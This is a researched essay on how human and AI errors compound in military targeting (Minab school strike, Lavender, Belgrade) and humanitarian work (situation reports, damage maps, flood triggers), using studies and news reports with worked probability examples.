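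The closest thing to automation bias that day happened on another ship, the frigate USS Sides. Its commander, David Carlson, noticed that the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's radar signals, and he concluded that it was an airliner. But he assumed that the Vincennes's crew, with their better radar, knew more than he did, and he kept his conclusion to himself.

In the Tornado case, the computer's operators accepted its wrong label. The Vincennes crew chose the wrong label themselves and overlooked accurate data that should have made them doubt it. A general instruction to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it wouldn't have helped the Vincennes crew read their screens. Telling them to trust Aegis more might not have helped either, because Rogers did rely on the system when he asked about track 4474.

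### Whether teams beat their best member

The shootdowns can't show how often a person and a machine do worse together than one of them would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examines this question using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, allowing a test for complementarity.

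They expressed the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive number means the team did better. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average team does better than about 74 per cent of people working alone.

| Team compared with | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
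|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Best member, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Best member, making decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Best member, creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Best member, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Best member, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was clear in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. Choosing which sites to strike or which villages to supply is a decision task. Drafting a situation report is closer to creating content. Teams had a small average gain on content-creation tasks, but it could be due to chance because only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks.

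It mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent. Together they reached 90 per cent. In a test with the same design, where the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73 per cent accurate. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so they would have done better by always following it.

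In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That fits the proof by Campagner and colleagues that a team beats the machine only if the person is right more often than wrong when overruling it. If soldiers were still much better than Maven at identifying tanks, as the older figures suggest, a team of the two would have a good chance of doing better than either alone. As the software becomes better than the soldiers at this task, their corrections become more likely to make the results worse.

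*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a 2024 trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnostic reasoning scores, even though GPT-4 scored much higher on its own. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access and 74 per cent for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

The results behind these averages differ greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of the variation in how teams compare with their best member reflects real differences rather than chance. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because whichever of the person and the AI scores higher in an experiment has probably had some luck, and an agency choosing between them in advance wouldn't know which would score higher.

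*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain when the studies from 2022 and 2023 were taken alone. That raised the possibility that teams were improving and the negative average was already out of date.

A follow-up by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) makes that less likely. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Teams again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did worse than their best member, by 0.35. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results reduced this loss to 0.20.

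Whether the AI explained its advice made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more from AI that did. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as something to test in future experiments, because studies with explanations may also differ in other ways.

AI agents did most of the work in the follow-up, which is not an independent replication. They found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and a model from another company checked further samples. Its decisions matched 90 per cent of the first screening decisions and 83 per cent of those made after a full reading, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may still make similar errors, so they want larger checks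 by independent people.

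## Shared data and short deadlines: the Minab school strike and other cases

If a person and an AI system rely on the same wrong record or flawed assumption, they will probably make the same mistake, however differently they work. This is called a common-cause error. Adding more checks does little to prevent it unless somebody consults a different source.

Suppose a target list includes 50 civilian sites, and the records for ten of them wrongly describe them as military. A reviewer and a software tool both rely on the records, so both miss all ten. On the other 40, the reviewer misses 20 per cent and the software 15 per cent, independently, so both miss 1.2 on average, which brings the total to about 11. Halving both miss rates on those 40 through training and better software would reduce the total by about one, while correcting the ten records would reduce it by nearly ten.

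Errors also coincide when each side assumes that the other has checked. Two checkers who each catch 80 per cent of errors when working alone would miss only 4 per cent between them if both stayed as careful together. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, they miss 25 per cent, more than the 20 per cent that one careful checker would miss. In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of this effect at nuclear sites, where extra guards can reduce security if each counts on the others.

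Overwork raises both a reviewer's own miss rate and the correlation between the reviewer's errors and the machine's. An independent check takes time, because the reviewer has to get a new image, phone someone or search the internet. A reviewer with too many cases will fall back on the quickest source, which is often the record that the machine has already used.

### The strike on the school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections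 at the earliest. By early December, news outlets had not reported a release.

Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times carried Bloomberg's two main accounts, one in June and one in September. The officials may have wanted to protect their own offices, and outsiders can't check their statements against the documents. Many other articles retell the same interviews, so they add little evidence.

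Reported death tolls differ. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). In March, Air Force Times reported at least 168 dead, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Defense One (2026) reported 175. Bloomberg reported nearly 200 dead in June but "more than 150" in September, including at least 123 children.

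#### A record that nobody corrected

The school building was once part of the neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It was fenced off and converted more than a decade before the strike, according to an Associated Press assessment carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images dates the dividing wall to between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reports. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

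An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, the analyst recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official targeting database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database. The New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst also told one other person.

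A person made this correct, independent observation more than six years before the attack. It got lost for the same reason as the hospital's coordinates at Kunduz, which dozens of people had but the gunship's crew did not.

The New York Times also reported that targeting officials were using imagery that was seven years out of date. The age of the images does not fully explain the error, because they would date from about 2019, when the walls were up and the play markings were already visible in commercial pictures. The Free Press Journal nevertheless says the officials' images did not show the school. The seven-year figure may be approximate, or the images may have been poor. People may also have looked at a school and seen a naval building because the file had led them to expect one.

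The database is a likely common cause. The military created it in the 1980s, and staff often update it by hand. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office said it had "long-standing deficiencies". Yet it remains the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, according to a targeting document that Bloomberg saw. A planner who checks a target against the no-strike list may therefore be consulting the same neglected records a second time.

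#### The days before the attack

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this order left less time to finalise targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that US Central Command (Centcom) built the coordinates for its strike on the school from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026).

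Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System under its old label, alongside other possible targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing such a list had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven.

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about it, compared it to Google Earth for war in an interview with Democracy Now!, with white dots that carry details of what is at each spot and whether it is friendly or hostile. The display is convenient for a busy planner, but a dot from a record checked last week can look just like one from a record that nobody has corrected for years.

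Maven also contained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If a school is listed in the file as a naval facility, such a draft could give a military lawyer a well-written argument based on the same mistake. There is no public account of whether that happened at Minab.

It is also unclear how many targets the AI proposed. The Washington Post reported hundreds of coordinates in the first 24 hours, while The Decoder reported roughly 1,000 suggestions from Claude. People had classified the Minab site as military years earlier, so neither figure is evidence that AI first identified it as a target.

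Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, officials told Bloomberg, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, and said that users of such tools often come to expect more than the contract covers. If these accounts are right, some staff were relying on Maven for a check that Palantir hadn't agreed to provide.

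No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site either. Such reviews were optional but had become routine, and the officials blamed the lack of one on staff cuts and a decision to leave the specialists out of planning. Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. A review might not have caught the error, but these specialists map the civilian surroundings of a target, so they would have had more reason than most to look beyond the target file.

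Centcom did vet targets before the war, according to the Los Angeles Times. If intelligence agencies rechecked Minab as part of that vetting, short deadlines can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers considered whether it was a valid target and still got it wrong.

### Whether people or AI failed

Three weeks after the strike, Albergotti reported in Semafor that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed the humans who compile target lists (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Analysts had overlooked changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have prevented it. Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

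By September, officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on AI. This is compatible with Albergotti's account. People created the wrong label and left it in place, and others then expected software to catch it. Even software capable of finding an error will miss it unless someone has connected it to the right data and set it to check.

Palantir added checking tools to Maven after the strike, and someone familiar with them told Bloomberg that the tools had already caught some anomalies. If so, Albergotti was probably right about what AI could have done, and the staff who thought Maven was already doing it were wrong.

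His own account also shows how such a check could be missed. In common practice, human reviewers look over targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd to software that compares satellite images in detail. His sources didn't know whether anyone requested this for Minab. But if staff were relying on Maven to flag problems, and the image comparison ran only after staff had flagged one, nothing would have triggered the comparison. According to The Free Press Journal, investigators found that the people involved remained highly confident that the site was a Guard facility.

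Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. That may be true if it means only that the software did what the contract required. The company has an interest in defining fault that narrowly, just as officials have an interest in sharing the blame with a contractor. A planner working on paper from the same database could have chosen the same building, so without the full report it is impossible to say how much difference Maven made.

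Earlier strikes are also hard to explain. In February 2024 the US attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's chief technology officer said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars reports that, according to Iraq's government, some of the sites hit were civilian. Even if that is correct, it doesn't show whether the software misidentified a site, an analyst did, or the attackers knew that civilians were nearby.

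A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had not taken every practicable step to identify the building before the Minab strike, and it found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The finding isn't binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed it and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

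### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the best-known report of an AI-generated target list, in +972 Magazine and Local Call. In it, six Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The officers said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

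Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were right. The army then allowed officers to use the list widely. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

That check could catch very few of the errors the officers described. The people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. The check would expose a mistake if the person marked was a woman, but any man in these groups would pass, even if the check took 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds.

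If 10 per cent of the names on the whole list were wrong, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Assuming the sample contained 300 names, its margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points, so the number could have been between 2,400 and 5,000. These figures are for people wrongly listed, not people killed. The sample may also have made the system look more accurate than it was. If the staff who checked the names used files containing the same outdated phone records as the software, they would have counted some of its errors as correct.

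A system can have a very low false-alarm rate even when 10 per cent of its marks are wrong. Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million inhabitants means wrongly marking about one non-militant in 600, a rate that would make the system look very accurate.

The Israeli military denied the main claims. It told the magazine that it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

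Later reporting supports parts of Abraham's account. In December 2024 The Washington Post also described Lavender as predicting how likely a person was to be a militant. Its sources said the army had once required two pieces of human-gathered intelligence to confirm a prediction, but cut this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some troops had attacked without any confirmation.

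The New York Times reported in the same month that officers often used phone activity across the wider neighbourhood to estimate how many civilians were in a building, and sometimes struck several hours after last locating the target. Phone data could therefore mislead the army about who a man was and how many others a strike would kill. Neither newspaper established Lavender's error rate, and the reported figure is still an anonymous claim about one sample.

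### Review time per target

Outsiders can estimate how carefully an organisation could have checked its targets, even when it publishes no error rates:

average review time = (number of reviewers × hours each works) / number of targets

Reviewing Lavender's 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Five people working 12-hour days could finish in three and a half days. At ten minutes a name, they would need more than three months.

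Nobody has published how many people checked the Iranian targets or how long they had. The size of Centcom's civilian-harm team gives an illustration. Suppose the team had to review 1,000 targets, with each person working 12 hours a day:

| Time before the attack | Average per target, team of ten | Average per target, team of one |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| One week | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |
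| Four weeks | 3 hours 22 minutes | 20 minutes |

If it takes half an hour to review a target properly, ten people would need just over four days and one person would need six weeks. In practice, the team wouldn't review every target, and many other people would also look at the files. Planners probably considered more targets than they struck, too. But the table shows that cutting the team by nine-tenths reduces the time available to review each target as much as cutting the preparation from ten days to one.

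Repairing the records takes far longer, and a review in the last week before a war could not replace it. According to the Los Angeles Times, the US began to update several thousand old target files on North Korea in 2017, when relations between the two countries deteriorated. The work required new satellite images and other intelligence, and the critical updates took more than a year.

### Whether faster processing leaves more time to think

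Supporters of military AI argue that it should improve judgement because it takes over the slow work of collecting and sorting data. The argument has some merit, since an analyst who spends hours looking for files has less time to work out what they mean. Faster sorting could also reveal a protected site in time to cancel a strike, or help a unit under attack defend itself.

In their post for the ICRC, Stewart and Hinds reply that armies tend to use the speed to increase the tempo of operations, which can raise the risk to civilians. They point to tactical patience, in which forces slow down to learn more before they attack.

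The same software can lead to either outcome. Suppose an analyst needs two and a half hours to gather information on each target and half an hour to think about it, so four targets fill a 12-hour day. Software then cuts the gathering to five minutes. If the commander still asks for four targets a day, the analyst has nearly three hours to think about each. If the commander asks for 20, thinking time stays at about half an hour per target. If the commander asks for 100, it falls to about two minutes.

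The evidence from Iran suggests that commanders mostly used the software to strike more targets. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, US officials valued Maven's speed because it let them keep hitting Iranian forces before those forces could recover. That is a military advantage, and an opening attack that destroys missiles on the ground may save lives on the attacker's side. But if analysts use the time saved to prepare more strikes, they can't also use it to judge each target more carefully.

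The case for hurrying depends on who sets the deadline. The Patriot crew who shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had about a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them. The US chose the date of its attack on Iran, and the school was a fixed site. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as acting in an emergency. The US wanted to strike many targets at once, so the missiles had to fly on the same day, but that didn't require staff to finish checking the buildings in the same short period.

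### When a machine's output returns as evidence

A single error can look like several independent confirmations once people enter it in their records. Suppose a building has an even chance of being military. An image model labels it "military", a label the model gives four times as often to military buildings as to civilian ones. The odds that the building is military are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Someone then saves the label in a database without noting its source.

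Months later, an analyst sees the model's label both on a screen and in the database, and mistakes the two for separate sources. Multiplying the odds by four again gives 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. A language model then summarises the analyst's report along with the database, and the next reader counts a third source, which raises the apparent probability to more than 98 per cent. The correct figure is still 80 per cent, because nobody has learned anything new about the building.

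This can happen without AI. On 7 May 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement office nearby, but an intelligence officer had worked out the wrong location from street numbers on maps. Reviewers looked for protected buildings near the coordinates, but their databases still placed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. Thomas Pickering, the diplomat who explained the error to Beijing, said reviewers had compared the coordinates with information an analyst had entered in the database for the same target, a process he called circular.

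AI can make such circles faster and harder to notice. A model can add thousands of labels in the time an analyst takes to add one, and a language model can restate an old claim in new words, so it no longer looks like a copy. Developers may also train the next version of a model on labels that reviewers approved. If the reviewers did not check them, the new version learns the old one's mistakes as correct answers.

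Machine output can also influence where people look for evidence. In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues analysed software that sends police to places where they have previously found crime. They proved that, given two neighbourhoods, the software would eventually send nearly all patrols to the one with more crime, even if the difference was tiny, because patrols record crime only where they go. Surveillance drones could become concentrated in the same way if they return to places where a model has already flagged suspects, but this is an inference from policing, and nobody has measured it in a war.

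Damage assessment should give an army a chance to learn that it was wrong. The Arms Control Association says that Maven can read damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. But a report that a missile destroyed the intended building doesn't show that the building was military. Lavender's users had even less chance to discover mistakes. Abraham's sources said that, to save time, the army had stopped doing its usual post-strike checks when the target was a low-ranking suspect. If the system had wrongly marked a civilian as a militant, the records might not be corrected after the civilian was killed.

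There is no public evidence that machine output helped keep the Minab record wrong. The label was a human error, and staff reviewed the building several times after 2019 without correcting the entry. A planner who saw only that others had reviewed it would have had more reason to trust the label after each review that missed the error.

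## How errors combine in humanitarian analysis and aid

Aid organisations also work from records that everyone assumes someone else has checked. One wrong figure in a shared report can affect many separate decisions, which makes these organisations' mistakes harder to trace than a missile strike on the wrong building.

### Situation reports

After an earthquake struck Myanmar in March 2025, the non-profit Data Friendly Space used an AI system called GANNET SituationHub to compile an overview of the crisis. GANNET uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model summarizes them. This makes invented claims less likely, but the summary can still repeat false claims from the documents.

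*Beyond the algorithm*, by Mahanta and Johnson, describes several errors in GANNET's output and how people corrected them. Mahanta and Johnson are writing about their own organisation's product and give no error rates, so their account shows how such errors happen but not how often they happen or how many went unnoticed.

In Myanmar, GANNET automatically took in government propaganda that resembled ordinary crisis reporting. The system could not tell the two apart, and the propaganda reached its output. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, a United Nations team, spotted it during a manual review, and staff at Data Friendly Space removed it from the analysis meant for aid organisations.

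People caught this error late, and they had also let it in, because people select every source that enters GANNET. The Paris Peace Forum's *GANNET* (2025), a summary of the project, says the data come from "reliable sources", but reliability here is only the judgement of whoever chose them. In Myanmar, the people who selected the sources had apparently not allowed for propaganda that copied the style of crisis reporting, and the language model used it like any other document.

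The reviewers could help because they knew the country, but local knowledge doesn't guarantee an independent check. The same unit used social media and news websites to make its own early maps of likely damage, according to UNDP's *Hours after the Myanmar quake*. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, reports that misleading AI-generated content spread widely after the earthquake. A reviewer who has already read a false story online may take an AI summary of it as confirmation. Satellite images offered a different kind of evidence. UNITAR, the UN institute whose satellite centre analysed them, calls its analysis the first reliable source on the earthquake's impact, though it has an interest in saying so.

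Another error came from how GANNET had imported and tagged its files. It cited a document by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, but took the information from a similar report about Cameroon. To catch this, a reviewer had to open the cited document and look for the information, because checking that the document existed would not have revealed the error. Analysts could correct the sentence, but the same mistake could recur in the next report unless the technical team corrected the tag.

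In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, GANNET repeatedly merged information on Gaza and the West Bank into a single analysis. In an invented example, 90 per cent of the 2 million people in one area need shelter, as do 10 per cent of the 3 million in another. The combined figure is 42 per cent, which is far too low for the first area and far too high for the second. Checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem, because every number behind the combined figure is correct. The technical team had to rebuild the system to work by governorate, a local administrative district.

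GANNET's operators deliberately left the names of certain organisations in the territories out of its output to protect staff and keep access to people in need. Mahanta and Johnson acknowledge that such rules make descriptions less accurate. The decision may be justified, but a reader who doesn't know about it could wrongly conclude that an unnamed organisation had nothing to do with an event.

Many aid workers use AI with less organised review than this. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, Vinck and Pham cite a 2025 survey of 2,539 people. Of these, 93 per cent had used AI tools, but only 22 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy. People who use AI may have been more likely to answer, so the 93 per cent figure could be too high.

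### Damage maps

Experts still produce most of the maps for the European Union's Copernicus emergency service by examining satellite images manually (Cioppa, Blua and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*). This is slow, and experts can't easily keep up when several disasters happen at once. Aid organisations therefore also use volunteers and AI models.

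After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, volunteers used satellite images to label buildings as undamaged, damaged or destroyed. IMPACT Initiatives' *Groundtruthing Open Street Map Building Damage Assessment* (2014) compared their labels with a field survey of 1,340 buildings. Only 36 per cent of the labels were right. Half of the buildings labelled undamaged had major damage or had collapsed, and only 16 per cent of those labelled destroyed had been destroyed.

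Most of the buildings wrongly labeled "undamaged" did look undamaged in the images, which were too coarse and, taken from overhead, couldn't show damage to walls or rooms. Volunteers also overestimated damage, especially in Tacloban, the city that received most media coverage. IMPACT Initiatives suggests that the news led them to expect destruction. That is plausible, but the field survey began 20 days after the typhoon, so repairs may explain some of the difference.

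Experts also miss damage when they work from images. After the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, a network of scientists missed 64 per cent of the buildings that a field survey found damaged, according to a study that IMPACT Initiatives cites.

*Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage* (Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder, 2025) reports tests of two AI models after the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye. One model came from Microsoft and its partners, the other from Google and the World Food Programme. The published percentages imply that seven of 38 hospitals and dialysis centres were damaged and that each model found three. Microsoft's model also raised two false alarms, and Google's raised one. Together the models found only four of the seven damaged facilities, so an agency that combined their alerts would still have missed three.

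Both models did much better on hospitals than on dialysis centres. Microsoft's model found all three damaged hospitals and Google's found two. Microsoft's found none of the four damaged dialysis centres and Google's found one. The researchers judged damage to the hospitals from satellite images, but used ground reports from a Turkish medical institute for the dialysis centres. Testing a model against human judgements of the same kind of image it analyses may therefore exaggerate its accuracy. However, the samples are tiny, and dialysis centres may be harder to identify.

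Some of the missed buildings had completely collapsed. One reason, according to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), is that rubble often falls outside a building's outline on the map, and Microsoft's software doesn't count it as part of that building. Ramachandran and colleagues also tried treating every facility in a badly damaged neighbourhood as damaged. Microsoft's model then found five of the seven, but its false alarms rose from two to four. This approach could help an agency choose a district for a mobile clinic, but it wouldn't show which hospitals were still standing.

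#### Combining people and models

Microsoft's HASTE system combines people and models more closely, because the model learns from labels that an analyst makes for the same disaster. The Rolling Fork figures below come from *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (2023), which describes a forerunner of HASTE. The other figures come from Robinson and colleagues.

| Disaster | How people checked the map | Damaged buildings found | Damage flags that were right |
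|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, Rolling Fork, US, 2023 | Field data | 80% | 86% |
| Hurricane, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | Reading the images | 96% | 82% |
| Hurricane, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | Reading the images | 86% | 71% |
| Hurricane, St Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | Reading the images | 76% | 91% |
| Cyclone, Toamasina, Madagascar, February 2026 | Reading the images | 97% | 79% |

Outside Rolling Fork, these figures measure agreement with a person who looked at the images, not with an inspector on the ground. If a house has flood damage under an intact roof, the analyst will probably label it undamaged. The model will learn to do the same, and the person checking the map will agree. A common-cause error like this would not lower the 96 per cent figure for Black River.

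At the Rolling Fork rates, the team would find 80 of 100 damaged buildings and wrongly flag another 13. The total of 93 would be close to the true number because the 20 misses and 13 false alarms partly cancel, so it would be a good basis for deciding how many tarpaulins to order. But the map would be wrong about 33 buildings, which matters if an agency uses it to decide which families get a tarpaulin.

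Checking more satellite images may not correct an error in a damage assessment. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings after three US hurricanes. Labels from different satellite images of the same building disagreed only 7 per cent of the time. Satellite and drone labels disagreed at least 29 per cent of the time, and the satellite labels generally indicated less damage. Two people who study satellite images can therefore agree and both be wrong. Without field inspections, the comparison can't show whether the drone labels were right.

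People can also misread drone images. Manzini and colleagues cite a study of Hurricane Laura in which people misjudged the damage in drone images of Lake Charles, Louisiana, leading to the demolition of houses that their owners could have repaired.

A second person corrects some mistakes but leaves many. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Can be Deceiving*, studied satellite labels from 187 people, mostly high-school students. A committee changed 37 per cent of the original labels. It still changed 21 per cent after a single reviewer had checked them, mostly on buildings where that reviewer had changed nothing. Nobody compared the committee's labels with the buildings themselves.

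Local labels are still valuable because models often do badly in new places. Cioppa and colleagues cite a survey that found no method reliable across different regions. Robinson and colleagues used past disasters to measure how much local labels help. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random damaged building above a random intact one. A conventional model trained on all available labels scored 0.88. Small models that each used only 10 per cent of the labels from one disaster scored up to 0.91, though they also had better image-processing software. The comparison didn't include an analyst working alone, so it doesn't demonstrate complementarity.

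Volunteers can provide the labels too. *Disaster mapping from satellites* (Kuzin, Simmons and colleagues, 2021) reports that training a damage detector on volunteers' marks can replace hundreds of hours of expert work with a few hours. The volunteers often disagree, so software has to reconcile their marks. *BCCNet* (2018) tested three methods for doing this on 32,932 images of buildings in Dominica after Hurricane Maria, labelled by 13 volunteers. The methods differed in accuracy, so a poor choice can waste some of the volunteers' work.

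### Acting on forecasts

Some aid organisations act before a disaster, following a plan agreed in advance. When a forecast passes a set value, called the trigger threshold, the plan releases money. In a plan for floods, for example, a release followed by a flood is a hit, a flood without a release is a miss, and a release without a flood is a false alarm.

In 2020 OCHA tested a two-step trigger in Bangladesh, based on forecasts for the Bahadurabad gauge on the Jamuna river. Agencies would prepare if the Global Flood Awareness System gave more than a 50 per cent chance that the flow over three days would exceed the one-in-five-year level. They would act if Bangladesh's forecasting centre predicted up to five days ahead that the water would rise at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level. Forecasts passed the first threshold on 4 July and the second on 11 July. The UN's emergency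 fund released about $5.2 million. Severe flooding followed, so the release was not a false alarm.

A flood that occurs once every five years on average would happen about four times in 20 years. Suppose, with invented rates, that two forecasts each detect 80 per cent of these floods and give a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Using one forecast would produce on average 3.2 hits, 0.8 misses and 1.6 false alarms. Requiring both forecasts to predict a flood would produce 2.6 hits, 1.4 misses and fewer than 0.2 false alarms, if their errors were independent.

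If the two forecasts' errors were correlated, there would be fewer misses but more false alarms than in this example, just as when both a reviewer and software must object to a target. Some correlation is likely because both forecasts depend on predictions of the same monsoon rain.

The 50 per cent threshold also reflects a choice. If a forecast is well calibrated, about half of its warnings at exactly 50 per cent will be false alarms. A simple rule for deciding whether to act is:

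chance of a flood > cost of acting / loss that acting would prevent

If early aid costs $5 million and would prevent $12.5 million of harm, the threshold should be 40 per cent. The harm prevented is difficult to estimate, but there is some evidence from Bangladesh. Ashley Pople and colleagues found that households given early cash in 2020 were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households the programme had not reached.

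#### When people can override the trigger

Fixed triggers exist partly because people delay acting on warnings. From late 2010, analysts repeatedly warned of a food crisis in Somalia, but donors did not greatly increase funding until the UN declared a famine in July 2011. A later study estimated that the crisis caused about 258,000 deaths.

A model can also miss a disaster that people recognise. In 2016 African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, insured Malawi against drought and used a model to decide when to pay. The model estimated that drought had affected about 21,000 people, while official assessments found more than 6 million in need, according to a 2017 report by the charity ActionAid. Field checks found that farmers had planted faster-maturing maize than the model assumed. The agency corrected the model and agreed to pay about $8 million, but only in November, seven months after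 Malawi declared an emergency.

Human intervention corrected that miss, though much too late for early action. Letting people cancel a release creates a different risk, that they will cancel a correct one. Suppose that over 20 years a trigger produces three hits, one miss and two false alarms, and a committee cancels both false alarms but also one of the correct releases. Total errors fall from three to two, but misses rise from one to two. Cases such as Malawi can't show how often overrides are right, and there is little published evidence on this.

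### When missing data looks like an absence of need

Missing data is easier to overlook than a number that looks wrong, and it can be mistaken for a finding. When volunteers mapped buildings after Typhoon Haiyan, they were told to leave a building's label unchanged if the image was unclear, and an unchanged label counted as "undamaged". That label therefore covered intact buildings, buildings with unclear images, and some that nobody had checked. If no earlier map existed, a house that the storm had swept away might not appear at all.

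A model trained on such a map would learn to classify unchecked buildings as intact. Cioppa and colleagues describe a similar problem with Copernicus maps, which mark damaged buildings but not intact ones, so an unmarked building may be either undamaged or unassessed.

HASTE marks buildings hidden by cloud as unknown. In Black River, cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings. If half of the visible 45,000 were damaged, a dashboard that counted the hidden buildings as intact would report about 20 per cent damage, when the true figure could be 50 per cent or more.

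Sometimes the lack of a report is a warning. Suppose a flood has badly damaged 10 per cent of villages. Of these, 70 per cent send no report because their phone masts are down, compared with 10 per cent of the other villages. Out of 1,000 villages, 70 badly damaged ones and 90 others are silent, so a silent village has a 44 per cent chance of being badly damaged. But software that ranks villages by the number of requests for help will put all the silent ones last, and an analyst with a long list may never reach them.

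Media attention affects which places have data. After Typhoon Haiyan, satellites photographed Tacloban dozens of times, while IMPACT Initiatives found that many other affected areas had no coverage. War can also affect where data is collected. Fighting cut off the towns of Bama and Banki in north-east Nigeria for much of 2016. In December an international review committee concluded that famine had probably occurred there between April and August, when outsiders could collect very little data.

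Even a complete damage map leaves out some needs. *When the ground shakes in a fractured state* (See, Opdyke and Banki, 2025) argues that recovery work in Myanmar needs data on more than the earthquake's visible effects. A family that had already fled fighting may need help even if its shelter is intact.

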